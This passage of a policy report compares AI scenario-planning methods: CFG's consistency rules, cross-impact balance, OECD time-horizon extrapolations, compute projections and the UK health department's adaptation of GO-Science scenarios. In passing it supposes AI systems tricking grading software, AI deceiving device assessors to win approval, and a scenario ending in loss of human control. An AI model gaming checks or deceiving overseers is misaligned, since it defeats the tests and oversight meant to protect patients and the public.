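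Even with that definition, the rule removes a future worth keeping. Suppose a Chinese company is 14 months ahead of everyone else. That company is the clear front-runner, but the leading American developer is behind and therefore counts as less than a year ahead, so the rule removes this future if there is no treaty. GO-Science takes the possibility of a Chinese lead more seriously. In its outlook to 2040 for Slow Burn, slower progress makes it more likely that China overtakes the US.

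The other three rules have problems as well:

- CFG says that it left out futures with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse. But the pair it lists for removal has guardrails set to 0, meaning that they fail, and this is the case it wanted to keep. It also says that open-weight models without large-scale misuse are not unlikely, only less relevant to policy. A reader who didn't know this could easily conclude from the scenarios that such models always end in disaster.
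- CFG discards an arms race without automated AI research, on the grounds that governments would not make AI such a priority without exponential gains. This seems doubtful, because two governments could each spend tens of billions of dollars just because they expected those gains.
- CFG discards futures with neither automated AI research nor scalable alignment, because alignment matters less when AI is less capable. Taken literally, this keeps only the slow-progress futures in which somebody has solved alignment. Yet in CFG's slow-progress scenario, Plateau, AI systems learn to trick the software that grades them, and nobody finds a general solution. CFG seems to have ignored the parameter in these futures without actually deleting them.

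Taken literally, the four rules leave 210 of the 512 combinations. They allow five of the eight combinations of alignment, automated research and rivalry, seven of the eight for front-runner, American lead and treaty, and three of the four for open-weight models and guardrails. They don't restrict agents, which can go either way, so the total is 5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210. CFG's staff then reduced the 210 to about ten by grouping similar futures. They asked whether changing a parameter would alter what a story meant for decision-makers, and if it wouldn't, they merged the two versions. Their judgment about what matters therefore narrowed the set proportionally more than the consistency checks did.

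After expert feedback, CFG published five core scenarios with two endings each:

- Plateau ends either with cheap, modest AI that people trust or with a wave of automated hacking.
- Big AI leads either to an economy full of AI agents or to a few companies that governments can't challenge.
- In Diplomacy, a major incident slows development, which then continues under tight control or gives way to an unstable pause.
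- Arms Race ends in war or a long standoff.
- Takeoff ends in a loss of human control or in a world with many advanced developers.

Although CFG worked with nine parameters, it introduces its five scenarios only by speed of progress and concentration of control. Readers therefore first see something close to the old grid of four scenarios.

### Cross-impact balance

Checking pairs shows only whether two outcomes can coexist. It can miss combinations in which every pair is tolerable but several mild pressures push against the same outcome. Cross-impact balance, which Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle developed in 2001, is a stricter check. Experts score how strongly each state of each factor promotes or hinders each state of every other factor, usually from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes), and the team then adds up the scores.

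Let *z* be a scenario that assigns the state *z*ᵢ to each factor *i*, and let *C*ᵢⱼ(*k*, *l*) be the score for the effect of state *k* of factor *i* on state *l* of factor *j*. The total support for state *l* of factor *j* is

θⱼ(*l*) = Σ *C*ᵢⱼ(*z*ᵢ, *l*), summing over every factor *i* other than *j*.

The scenario is consistent if θⱼ(*z*ⱼ) ≥ θⱼ(*l*) for every factor *j* and every state *l*. That is, each factor must be in the state that the rest of the scenario supports most, though ties are allowed. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) illustrates this with five people who influence one another's opinions on a public question. Each can agree, disagree or be indifferent, so there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations, of which only two are consistent.

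This smaller example uses three of GO-Science's factors, each either low or high. The numbers are invented, but the directions of the relationships between factors follow GO-Science's account, in which security tends to lag behind capability and people use AI more when it is more capable and more secure.

| Effect of | Security low | Security high | Adoption low | Adoption high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
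| Capability low | −2 | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Capability high | +2 | −2 | −2 | +2 |
| Security low | – | – | +1 | −1 |
| Security high | – | – | −1 | +1 |

All other scores are zero, so nothing in the example affects capability, and either level of it passes. One possible scenario combines high capability, low security and high adoption, as in Take-Off. Low security gets +2 and high security gets −2, so low security passes. High adoption gets +2 from high capability and −1 from low security, for a total of +1. Low adoption gets −2 and +1, for a total of −1. High adoption therefore passes too, and the scenario is consistent. Of the other seven combinations, only the opposite one is consistent, with low capability, high security and low adoption, much like Slow Burn.

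Now suppose the experts think security matters more to users, and raise its effect on adoption from 1 to 3. With high capability and low security, high adoption now gets 2 − 3 = −1 and low adoption gets +1. The two consistent scenarios become very capable but insecure AI that few people use, and less capable but secure AI that many people use. If the experts choose 2, the scores tie and all four scenarios pass. Few experts could say with confidence whether the right number is 1, 2 or 3.

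A team should therefore also look at near misses. Weimer-Jehle measures how far each factor's chosen state falls short of the best-supported one and takes the largest shortfall as the scenario's inconsistency. A shortfall of 1 could easily be a scoring error, while a large one may mean that the team has left something out. In the original example, the combination of high capability, high security and high adoption fails badly because high security scores −2 and low security scores +2. But if the team added global cooperation and judged that it strongly promotes security (+3 for high security and −3 for low), high security would score +1 and low security −1, and the combination would pass. GO-Science explains the secure AI in Augmented Growth in roughly this way.

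The method requires experts to score *N*(*N* − 1)*s*² cells for *N* factors with *s* states each, which comes to 750 for GO-Science's six factors and five levels. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, used a language model to simulate a panel of five experts on Germany's energy transition. The simulated experts debated and then agreed on 15 factors, three states for each, and all 1,890 scores. These factors and states give over 14 million possible combinations.

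The simulated experts also rated their confidence in each score. Ross and Ross then ran the analysis 10,000 times to see which futures kept appearing, varying the scores more when confidence was low and adding random shocks. This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty about whether a score should be 1 or 3. The process also produced a transcript of over 250,000 words, so sceptics can look up the reasoning behind any score.

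But one model played all five experts, so their agreement is weak evidence that real specialists would agree. The confidence ratings have the same weakness. A shared mistake could persist through all 10,000 runs, since the random variation is centred on the model's own scores. Ross and Ross allow human experts to step in at any stage, and a regulator should probably use the model for a first draft and have specialists correct the scores that decide which scenarios pass. They also warn that a scenario can pass the consistency test and still make a poor story because its states are hard to explain together.

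Abdelwahed and colleagues point out that morphological analysis and cross-impact balance both select end states, so someone still has to work out how the world reaches them. The order of events can matter a lot. A hospital that buys AI before safety standards exist is in a different position from one that buys the same equipment afterwards. Their program, Polyscene, generates sequences of events instead. Given the relations between six countries in January 2021 and a limit of five events, it found eight possible stories, which included all three wars that broke out among those countries over the next five years. But they built Polyscene after those wars had started, so this is only weak evidence that it would have helped anyone at the time.

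### Futures that the short list leaves out

The GO-Science scenarios are fairly well spread. Adding up the differences between two scenarios' six scores puts the closest pair, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, 8 points apart out of a possible 24, and Slow Burn and Take-Off 17 apart. But a well-spread set can still combine factors in ways that make it impossible to separate their effects.

Take-Off is the only scenario with a capability score of 5, and it also has the lowest security score. If the devices regulator's fresh-approval rule fails in Take-Off, the reason may be that highly capable AI produces far more updates than the assessors can handle. The regulator could then hire more assessors or automate some of the checks. But the rule may instead fail because the AI deceives the assessors, and then faster checks would only get dangerous products approved sooner. To tell these causes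 apart, the regulator needs a scenario in which AI is both very capable and secure, which the set lacks.

Adoption causes a different problem, because every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of 4 or 5. GO-Science generally assumes that more capable AI leads to more adoption, but it concedes that high capability could coexist with low adoption if access is heavily constrained or if organisational, legal and cultural barriers persist. The invented scores above show that this result can easily arise.

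This gap matters especially to a regulator because its own rules could bring about the missing scenario. If approval takes three years, hospitals may go without software that reads scans better than any radiologist, and patients will die of cancers it would have caught. In the GO-Science set, low adoption appears only in Slow Burn, where AI is less capable and patients lose less by going without it. A regulator that relied on the set would see plenty of reasons to be strict and would tend to underestimate the harm strict rules can do.

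Open-weight models are a third case. The only scenario with a distribution score of 5 has a capability score of 1, so an official drafting rules on open-weight models would test those rules mainly in a world where AI progress has slowed. In Take-Off, notable developers have stopped releasing such models. No scenario in the set covers a world where anyone can download AI that outperforms human experts.

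The 2023 set covered these combinations better. In GO-Science's earlier scores, Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge combined a capability of 5 with a safety of 4, and Unpredictable Advanced AI combined a capability of 5 with open access and a use score of only 2. GO-Science later merged the two into Take-Off because they overlapped. That made room for Augmented Growth, a more hopeful scenario that the earlier set lacked. The change was therefore defensible for a general audience, but it was worse for anyone regulating very capable AI.

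Any short list of scenarios will leave gaps. Even if each of the six factors added a fixed amount to the cost of a rule, a team would need at least seven scenarios to work out all six amounts, and far more if the factors affected one another. But every extra scenario takes time to research, and officials have to read it and test their rule against it. CFG aimed for about ten scenarios to avoid overwhelming its readers, and even ten is a lot for a busy agency.

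The best compromise is probably to keep the five published scenarios and add one or two variants for the rule being considered. The regulator picks the two factors most likely to determine whether the rule works and checks whether the set includes all four combinations of high and low. If one is missing, the regulator takes the nearest scenario, changes one score and writes a paragraph explaining how that could happen. For the devices regulator, the variants could be Take-Off with secure AI and Augmented Growth with an adoption score of 1, perhaps because insurers refuse to cover hospitals that rely on AI.

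## Putting numbers on a scenario

"Slow progress" could mean that scan-reading software hardly changes before 2030, or that it improves every year but by less than it used to. Numbers can make clear which of these a scenario describes. They also make the scenario look more certain than it is, and arithmetic that works for one kind of number gives meaningless results with another.

### Scores, trends and model outputs

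GO-Science's scores from 1 to 5 and the OECD's indicators of AI capability are ordinal, meaning that they only put things in order. A 4 is more than a 2, but it can't be read as twice as much, because nobody has shown that the steps between scores are equal or that a score of zero would mean no capability. If the labels 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 were replaced with 1, 2, 3, 10, 50, they would carry the same information, because the order would be the same, but the second-highest score would be five times the second-lowest. Any conclusion that would change with the labels is therefore a result of how the scores were labelled.

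An official can therefore rank scenarios by score, find the median, or say that a problem arises only at 4 and above. The relabelling doesn't preserve averages, sums or ratios. Adding up the differences between two GO-Science scenarios gives a useful but rough measure of how well spread the set is, because it treats all the steps as equal.

Benchmark scores have a similar problem. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) compares them to a maths test on which one person gets 6 out of 10 and another gets 4. The first person got 50% more answers right, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better at maths. The size of a difference is meaningful only on an interval scale, where every step is the same size, as with degrees Celsius. Ratios such as "twice as much" also require a true zero, as on the Kelvin scale.

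To extrapolate a trend is to take a measurement and assume a rate of growth. The time horizon is measured in hours, which have a true zero, so 12 hours can be doubled to 24. But the result is twice the human working time, not twice the ability. Lewis points out that if ability rose in proportion to the time horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released within three months of each other, would be a bigger advance than everything before it.

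A model calculates its output from equations that link quantities such as adoption, wages and unemployment. Users can do any arithmetic with the output. They can also change one input and see what happens, which a simple trend doesn't allow. But the output is only as good as the equations and the guesses that go into them, and the guesses can change quickly. Three months after publishing a model of AI timelines, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is AI so useful that a developer would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it.

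### The OECD's four scenarios

Hobbs and colleagues used scores and trends together. They reviewed the literature, interviewed experts and applied standard foresight methods, such as horizon scanning and technology road mapping, using evidence available up to October 2025. They then extrapolated trends to make the stories more concrete, so the numbers alone don't determine them.

In Progress Stalls, developers hit fundamental limits soon after 2025, and the best AI of 2030 closely resembles the best AI of 2025. In Progress Slows, AI becomes a useful assistant for well-defined tasks that take people hours or days, but it still learns poorly after release. In Progress Continues, AI completes many month-long professional tasks on a computer and can learn on the job to some extent. In Progress Accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people on most or all cognitive tasks, partly because AI helps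 to develop AI. Hobbs and colleagues asked experts what they expected, and the answers fell around Progress Slows and Progress Continues, though all of them thought a wide range of outcomes plausible.

The OECD's nine indicators compare AI with people, and a score of 5 means roughly human-level ability.

| Ability | Late 2024 and Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
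| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Metacognition here means a system's ability to check its own reasoning and calibrate its confidence. The scores for 2030 are hypothetical and coarse. In Progress Slows, creativity, memory, vision and both physical abilities improve by less than a point, so their scores are the same as in Progress Stalls. The starting scores describe AI in late 2024, almost a year before the cutoff for the rest of the evidence.

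The main scenarios assume that different abilities keep improving at roughly their current relative rates. Each has two variants that drop this assumption:

- Progress Stalls has AI as a Narrow Tool, with problem solving at 3 thanks to gains in areas like coding and maths, and Simple AI Agents, with metacognition at 3.
- Progress Slows has Simple Robots, with both physical abilities at 3, and Socially-Limited AI, with social interaction at 2.
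- Progress Continues has Forgetful AI, with social interaction at 2 and both problem solving and memory at 3, and Digital-Only AI, with vision at 3 and both physical abilities at 2.
- Progress Accelerates has Artificial General Intelligence, with every ability at 5, and Superintelligence, with everything above 5 except the two physical abilities, which are at 5.

For some regulators, the variants matter more than the main scenarios. In Progress Continues, scan-reading software might keep learning in the hospital after the devices regulator has approved it, so a rule about manufacturers' updates wouldn't cover some of the changes. In Forgetful AI, the software reads scans just as well but can't learn anything lasting on its own, so the rule would cover a much larger share of them.

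### How the OECD extrapolated time horizons

An annex to the OECD paper converts seven benchmarks into time horizons at a 50% success rate and projects them to mid-2030. The projections below leave out the Progress Accelerates scenario. In that scenario, the horizon for driving is a day and all the others are longer than a month.

| Task | Starting horizon (minutes) | Doubling time (months) | Stalls | Slows | Continues |
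|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific questions | 741 | 2.5 | 1 day | >1 month | 1 month |
| Mathematics | 119 | 2.9 | 3 hours | 17 days | >1 month |
| Software engineering | 137 | 7 | 4 hours | 2 days | 24 days |
| Driving | 93 | 20 | 3 hours | 10 hours | 1 day |
| Computer use | 1.8 | 4 | 3 minutes | 3 hours | >1 month |
| Web navigation | 2.5 | 5 | 4 minutes | 1 hour | 14 days |
| Simulated robotics | 1.8 | 6 | 3 minutes | 1 hour | 2 days |

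Progress Stalls allows one more doubling and then a plateau. The other scenarios differ in how the doubling time changes. If the first doubling takes *d* months and each later one takes *r* times as long as the one before, then *n* doublings take

*d*(1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*ⁿ⁻¹) months.

In Progress Continues, *r* = 1. For software engineering, eight doublings take 56 months, roughly the time from the evidence cutoff to mid-2030. They increase 137 minutes to 137 × 2⁸ = 35,072 minutes, or 24 days. In Progress Slows, *r* = 1.3, so the first four doublings take 43 months and the fifth isn't finished by mid-2030.

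Progress Accelerates has *r* = 0.9, so the doubling times always add up to less than 7 / (1 − 0.9) = 70 months, however many doublings there are. The formula therefore makes the time horizon infinite by August 2031, whatever happens in AI research. Hobbs and colleagues admit that the 10% speed-up is fairly arbitrary. They calculate that the scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling were 30% faster than the last, in 2034 if it were 3% faster, and in 2037 with no speed-up at all. The 2037 date implies about 20 doublings, which would take the horizon from 137 minutes to more than two million hours. Yet the other projections in the same annex stop at a horizon of one month, because Hobbs and colleagues assume that the measure breaks down beyond that.

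A few figures in the annex are inconsistent. The horizon for scientific questions is "1 month" in Progress Continues but "more than 1 month" in Progress Slows, which would mean that slower progress produces better AI. With a doubling time of 2.5 months, both should be well over a month. The annex also gives the starting horizon of GPT-5, OpenAI's best model at the time, as 217 minutes in one place and 137 in another. The correct figure is 137 minutes, and the error probably came from writing 2 hours 17 minutes as 217.

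The unit of time is the bigger source of confusion. The annex counts a month as 43,830 minutes, which includes every hour of the day and night. A person working 40 hours a week would need about 18 weeks to work that long. Likewise, the "24 days" for software engineering in Progress Continues equals 72 eight-hour working days. The accompanying story describes tasks that take a person about a month, and an official who took both at face value would be off by a factor of three or four.

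AI has also advanced faster than the scenarios projected. Counting from October 2025, the software horizon should have reached about 8 hours by November 2026 in Progress Continues, and about 9 in Progress Accelerates. Kinniment and colleagues put public models at up to 27 hours that month. They used different tasks, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Progress Stalls is clearly out of date for software, because it has AI stuck at about four hours in 2030, and AI passed that level around the time the OECD published the paper. Progress could still stall, but a regulator testing a rule against a plateau should set the plateau at the late-2026 level.

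### What a different doubling time does

The following calculation illustrates how sensitive such projections are. It starts from an estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. December 2030 is 58 months later than February 2026, so a horizon that starts at *H* hours and doubles every *d* months ends at *H* × 2^(58/*d*) hours. The table converts this into work-years of 2,000 hours.

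| Horizon in February 2026 | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 0.8 work-years | 190 work-years |
| 12 hours | 1.9 work-years | 425 work-years |
| 66 hours | 10 work-years | 2,300 work-years |

The long-run doubling time is seven months, and the newer rate from Kinniment and colleagues is 3.6 months. Starting from 12 hours, using the newer rate raises the answer from about two work-years to over 400. The starting value matters much less, because an error in it stays proportionally the same while an error in the growth rate compounds with every doubling. METR (2026) gives the long-run doubling time as both 196 days and 7 months, but 196 days is nearer six and a half months. Using 196 days instead of the rounded figure raises the answer from 1.9 work-years to 3.1.

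None of these results is a forecast, partly because the calculation combines numbers from different sets of tasks. METR's earlier tasks were mainly self-contained problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks. Few of them were very long, and for many of the very long ones METR had only an estimate of how long a person would take. The November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America.

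Comparing the two is misleading because 12 hours on the old tasks and 12 hours on the new ones needn't require the same ability. If the horizon had doubled every 3.6 months from 12 hours in February, it would have reached about 68 hours by November, but Kinniment and colleagues found at most 27. A line from 12 to 27 gives a doubling time of nearly eight months. Neither the shortfall nor the longer doubling time shows that progress slowed. A trend is only meaningful if somebody has tested the older and newer models on the same tasks.

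The measure also loses its meaning at this length. METR counts only coherent tasks that people can't easily split up, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as one-hour tasks. Nobody can time a skilled person on a task that takes 400 years. Projects of that size need teams, and teams spend much of their time dividing up and checking work, which a time horizon doesn't measure.

Cotra's experience suggests that such projections deserve little weight, even over a year. In January 2026, her median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, a little above the old trend. By March, she thought this was much too low because of the 12-hour estimate. November's figure of 27 hours is quite close to her original forecast, though the tasks had changed again. A regulator who rewrote a rule after each of these estimates would have made two changes with very little reason.

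### CFG's projections of computing power

CFG put numbers on its scenarios by projecting the compute used in the largest training run completed each year. The projections start from 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the estimated training compute of xAI's Grok 3, which CFG counts as a 2024 run. Each scenario has a yearly growth factor and a rate at which growth slows, since developers will probably run short of electricity, chips and data.

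CFG's written explanation gives no formula for the slowdown, and there are at least two ways to apply it. One is to multiply the whole growth factor by the slowdown rate each year. In Plateau, growth would then be 2.5-fold in the first year, 2.5 × 0.7 = 1.75-fold in the second, and so on. The other is to multiply only the part of the factor above 1, since a factor of 1 means no growth. Plateau's second-year growth would then be 1 + 1.5 × 0.7 = 2.05-fold. The last two columns below are illustrative calculations for 2030. They use the full growth factor in 2025 and don't adjust for events in the stories.

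| Scenario | Growth factor | Slowdown rate | Whole factor shrinks (FLOP) | Only growth above 1 shrinks (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 2.5 | 0.7 | 5.3 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁸ |
| Big AI | 3 | 0.8 | 1.2 × 10²⁸ | 5.0 × 10²⁸ |
| Diplomacy | 3.25 | 0.85 | 4.7 × 10²⁸ | 1.2 × 10²⁹ |
| Arms Race | 3.25 | 0.875 | 7.3 × 10²⁸ | 1.5 × 10²⁹ |
| Takeoff | 3.5 | 0.9 | 1.7 × 10²⁹ | 2.9 × 10²⁹ |

The choice barely affects the result for Takeoff but changes it twentyfold for Plateau. If the whole factor shrinks, Plateau's growth factor drops below 1 in the fourth year, so the largest runs get smaller. CFG may have intended this, because developers in that scenario stop training large new models in 2028. Anyone who reuses the projection should take the yearly rates from CFG's table instead of rebuilding them from the description.

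Takeoff also ends above 10²⁹ FLOP either way, which is the feasible limit by 2030 for a model trained from scratch, according to CFG's main source. CFG allows runs to exceed that limit when developers build on earlier training. It also adjusts the trend for events. For example, the invasion of Taiwan cuts growth in one ending of Arms Race, and a major incident does the same in Diplomacy.

CFG stresses that training compute and capability aren't directly correlated. Two scenarios could have training runs of similar size but very different AI capabilities, because developers may find better algorithms or use their computing power differently. So the projection helps show which developers a legal threshold would cover, but is much less useful for judging how dangerous their models would be.

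### Scoring automated AI research

CFG's other projection is meant to show how far AI can automate AI research. It uses RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of seven machine-learning research tasks that human experts have also attempted. On each task, the starting solution scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1. The best AI score in 2024 was 0.75. CFG adds about 0.05 to 0.1 a year in its slower scenarios and 0.2 to 0.25 in its faster ones, and expects scores to level off at around 1.7 unless superintelligent AI finds new kinds of solution.

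CFG chose these steps to fit the stories. It had already decided that research speeds up in Takeoff, so the scores aren't evidence that Takeoff is plausible. The steps also don't quite follow the stated rule. Takeoff's score rises by 0.46 in one year to 1.21 in 2025, which is the median prediction on the forecasting site Metaculus.

There is also no formula for turning a score into a speed-up. CFG defines automated AI research as a process at least three times faster, but a model that scores 1.5 doesn't make research twice as fast as one that scores 0.75. Writing better code for one experiment may save little time if researchers then wait a week for chips to run it on.

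METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated the speed-up directly. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR put the pace at roughly twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees had estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered those answers very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. A scenario writer should probably use the company-wide range and drop the RE-Bench scores. CFG's threefold threshold is at the top of that range, although the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.

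### From capability to jobs and growth

A regulator usually needs to know how many firms a rule would cover, how many incidents to expect, how many jobs are at stake or how many hours its inspectors would need. Estimating any of these from a time horizon or a FLOP count takes several further assumptions.

When a law uses a compute threshold, the number of firms it covers is the easiest figure to estimate. Epoch AI projects how many notable models will exceed various thresholds through 2030. Its conservative and aggressive scenarios vary investment in the largest training run, the total number of models each year, and the number of models close to the largest. The counts are less reliable for low thresholds. At 10²³ FLOP, the true number of published models could easily be four times the projection, because Epoch AI counts only notable ones. The regulator must then convert the number of models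 into a number of firms, since one developer may release several models.

Small differences in method can decide whether a rule applies to anyone. In the Plateau calculations above, a 10²⁸ FLOP threshold would cover no developers in 2030 if the whole growth factor shrinks, but at least one if only the part above 1 shrinks.

For most other quantities, the regulator has to estimate what AI does in ordinary workplaces, and benchmarks are a poor guide. Naam estimates that, at an 80% success rate, AI could handle tasks of about 16 minutes in OpenAI's own research and 9 minutes in Google's, while the task lengths inferred from benchmarks were 33 and 41 times longer. If the 33-fold gap stayed constant, AI's performance on real work would trail its benchmark results by five doublings in task length, or 18 months at the newer rate and about three years at the older one. Naam argues that the gap is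 growing, which would lengthen the delay.

Cost matters too, because employers won't use AI that is more expensive than a person. METR has proposed measuring an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which AI and people achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a first trial, in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. People needed about $2,500 of work for each 1% improvement. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, so people were better value than all six models at budgets above $3,300. This is one unusual task, and newer models may do better, but a regulator could make the same comparison for reading scans or checking invoices.

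A simple economic model shows what else is missing. Suppose AI can do tasks that make up a share *s* of the economy's costs, a share *a* of businesses adopt it, and it cuts the cost of those tasks by a share *c*. Productivity then rises by roughly *s* × *a* × *c*. For illustration, let *s* = 0.4 and *c* = 0.2. In GO-Science's Augmented Growth, about half of businesses adopt AI, so the gain is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 4%. If 80% adopt it in Transformation Economy, the gain is 6.4%.

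Each input is open to dispute:

- The OECD's scores can't supply *s*, because nobody knows which tasks a problem-solving score of 4 covers. Hobbs and colleagues cite a test on digital tasks from 44 occupations, in which graders rated AI's work as good as a person's or better 47.6% of the time. But the test's designers had specified every task precisely, which employers seldom do.
- Adoption depends on price, law and trust as well as capability.
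- For *c*, Hobbs and colleagues cite trials of coding assistants that disagree about whether there was any saving. In one, developers completed tasks at a 26% higher rate, which means about 21% less time per task. In another, experienced developers took roughly 20% longer, while believing that AI had made them faster. All of these tools are now old.

The model also assumes that displaced workers find other jobs straight away, so it leaves out unemployment. It leaves out spending and foreign ownership too, so it can't reproduce the weak growth of Transformation Economy. Before using any economist's estimate of growth from AI, a regulator should check what the estimate assumes about displaced workers.

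Estimating job losses requires another assumption, about whether employers will use the time they save to cut staff or to produce more. At OpenAI, agents' success rate on research tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35% between March and October 2026, yet the company was still hiring people for safety research. A fast-growing AI developer is not a typical employer, but the example shows why a capability trend alone isn't enough to estimate job losses.

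### Estimating incidents and inspection hours

The expected number of incidents is the number of systems in use multiplied by how often people use each one, the chance of an error per use, and the chance that an error causes harm before anyone catches it. Better AI may reduce the error rate but also increase use and make radiologists less watchful, so the total could rise or fall. A new duty to report can also raise the number of reported incidents without any change in safety.

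Inspection hours are easier to estimate. In an invented example, the devices regulator oversees 300 AI products, each update takes 30 hours to assess, and an assessor works 1,500 hours a year. If each product is updated twice a year, the agency needs 18,000 hours, or 12 assessors. If each is updated twelve times a year, it needs 72 assessors, or 24 if their own AI tools cut each review to 10 hours.

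The agency can count the products it regulates and measure how long its reviews take. The number of updates is harder to project, because it depends on manufacturers' testing costs, how many updates hospitals will tolerate, and the approval rule. A company that must seek approval for every change will probably combine its changes into fewer updates. The agency can't work out any of this from a doubling time for AI capability. It would do better to choose a low and a high number of updates for each scenario, ask manufacturers whether they are realistic, and calculate how many updates would leave it short of assessors.

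## Adapting a broad scenario to one policy area

The devices regulator needs update counts and review hours, but a health department reading the same five scenarios would want to know, for example, whether hospitals could get out of a contract with an AI supplier, or who would apply for jobs in care homes. The UK's Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) has already rewritten some of the scenarios, and the Government Office for Science published a short account of how DHSC did this. DHSC wanted to find out where its current strategies would fail and identify actions that would work in several futures.

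### How DHSC rewrote the scenarios

The Department of Health and Social Care kept the framework of six critical uncertainties but assumed that AI would be highly capable instead of treating capability as uncertain. It focused on how the UK would deploy AI, govern it and capture its value. It then redefined four of the other uncertainties for health and care.

| Uncertainty | In the GO-Science set | In DHSC's version |
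|---|---|---|
| Access | How concentrated frontier development is, and how open and affordable the models are | Whether the infrastructure and skills exist to deploy AI at scale, and what dependencies this creates |
| Security | Whether AI stays under control, and how well malicious actors can exploit it | Whether governance can manage the risks without holding back competitiveness |
| Adoption | How widely people use AI and how much autonomy they give it | How deeply AI is integrated into the system, and whether this builds domestic capability or ties the system to one platform |
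| Global cooperation | How far countries cooperate on AI, and whether rivalry leads to conflict | Whether the UK builds or buys its AI, and how much it influences international standards |

DHSC next chose the three scenarios with the most capable AI: Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It extended each one further into the future to see how the system would cope with more extreme but still plausible conditions.

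Officials then asked the same two layers of questions about every scenario. The first covered strategy: capability and readiness, value and sovereignty, and competitive position. The second covered effects on the health system, the care system, patients' experience, the workforce and equity. That makes eight topics across three scenarios, or 24 sets of answers, few enough to compare side by side. Without a fixed list, writers tend to cover whatever is most striking in each scenario, and readers can't tell whether a scenario omits equity because AI has no effect on it or because the writer forgot it.

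Finally, DHSC tested the drafts in interviews with clinicians, regulators, academics, people from the AI sector, its own teams and agencies, other parts of government and outside experts. Interviewees commented on whether the scenarios were credible and complete, and on the opportunities and threats each might bring. Analysts anonymised the transcripts and labelled each passage by topic to look for themes across interviews. DHSC used the results to refine the scenarios while keeping the logic of the originals.

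Coding makes it harder for a team to remember only the remarks that suit its draft. But the themes depend on whom the team interviews, and the published list of groups doesn't include patients or unpaid carers, although patients' experience and equity were two of the topics. Clinicians can describe what happens to patients, but they may not know why somebody gave up on an AI booking system and never came in.

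### What DHSC lost by assuming capable AI

AI improves substantially even in the slow-progress scenarios, and hospitals have AI tools worth buying in every scenario, so the assumption about capability is less bold than it sounds. It also lets a health department avoid using its workshops to debate AI progress, a question it can't settle.

DHSC didn't hold AI capability fully constant across its three scenarios. Capability is far higher in Take-Off than in the other two, so if a staffing plan fails only in Take-Off, capability could be the reason.

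The bigger loss is everything else in the two scenarios DHSC dropped, Slow Burn and Open Frontier. In both, public attitudes deter some uses of AI in healthcare. DHSC kept only scenarios with high adoption, so it cannot test its plans against a health service that uses little AI. If it trained fewer radiologists because it expected software to read most scans, that plan would look sensible in all three remaining scenarios but could go badly wrong in Slow Burn.

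Open Frontier would also have suited DHSC's questions about sovereignty and lock-in. Organisations in this scenario can adapt a capable open-weight model to their needs more cheaply than in any other, so a hospital would find it easiest to leave a supplier. Chinese systems also set the standard in much of the world, which raises different worries about dependence. None of the scenarios DHSC kept has a distribution score above 3. If there was room for only one more scenario, Open Frontier was probably the one to add.

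DHSC leaves labour displacement out of its list of redefined uncertainties and instead makes workforce a topic in every scenario. This works well for jobs inside the health service, since officials have to consider nurses and carers in each future, but less well for job losses elsewhere. In GO-Science's outlook for Transformation Economy, displaced office workers move into sectors such as care for much lower wages, while income tax revenue falls. Care homes would then have more applicants, and the government would have less money to pay for care. Somebody who asked only how AI changes a carer's work could easily miss both effects, although the original scenarios do cover displacement.

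Some of the redefined uncertainties are partly choices for the UK government. Whether the UK builds or buys its AI depends on what ministers decide to fund as well as on foreign suppliers. Whether governance can manage risk without harming competitiveness also depends partly on government decisions. This makes it harder to keep the scenarios as a policy-free baseline. If DHSC's version of Transformation Economy has the health service buying everything from two American companies, officials can't use it to test a programme for building British alternatives, because the scenario already rules that programme out. It would be cleaner for the scenario to describe what foreign suppliers offer, at what price and on what terms, and leave building and buying as policy options.

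Extending the scenarios makes sense for health, because training a hospital consultant takes well over a decade. But GO-Science warns that outcomes become much more uncertain after 2030, and its outlooks to 2040 are only a few paragraphs long. Most of the extension must therefore be DHSC's own work, and readers would need to know which parts are.

The published account describes the method, but not the finished scenarios, the number of interviews, the end date of the extended versions or the actions that worked across the different scenarios. DHSC doesn't seem to have published these separately, so outsiders can't check the work yet. The case is good evidence that a department can adapt the scenarios without starting again, but there is no public evidence that doing so changed a policy.

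### How climate scenarios became national and sectoral ones

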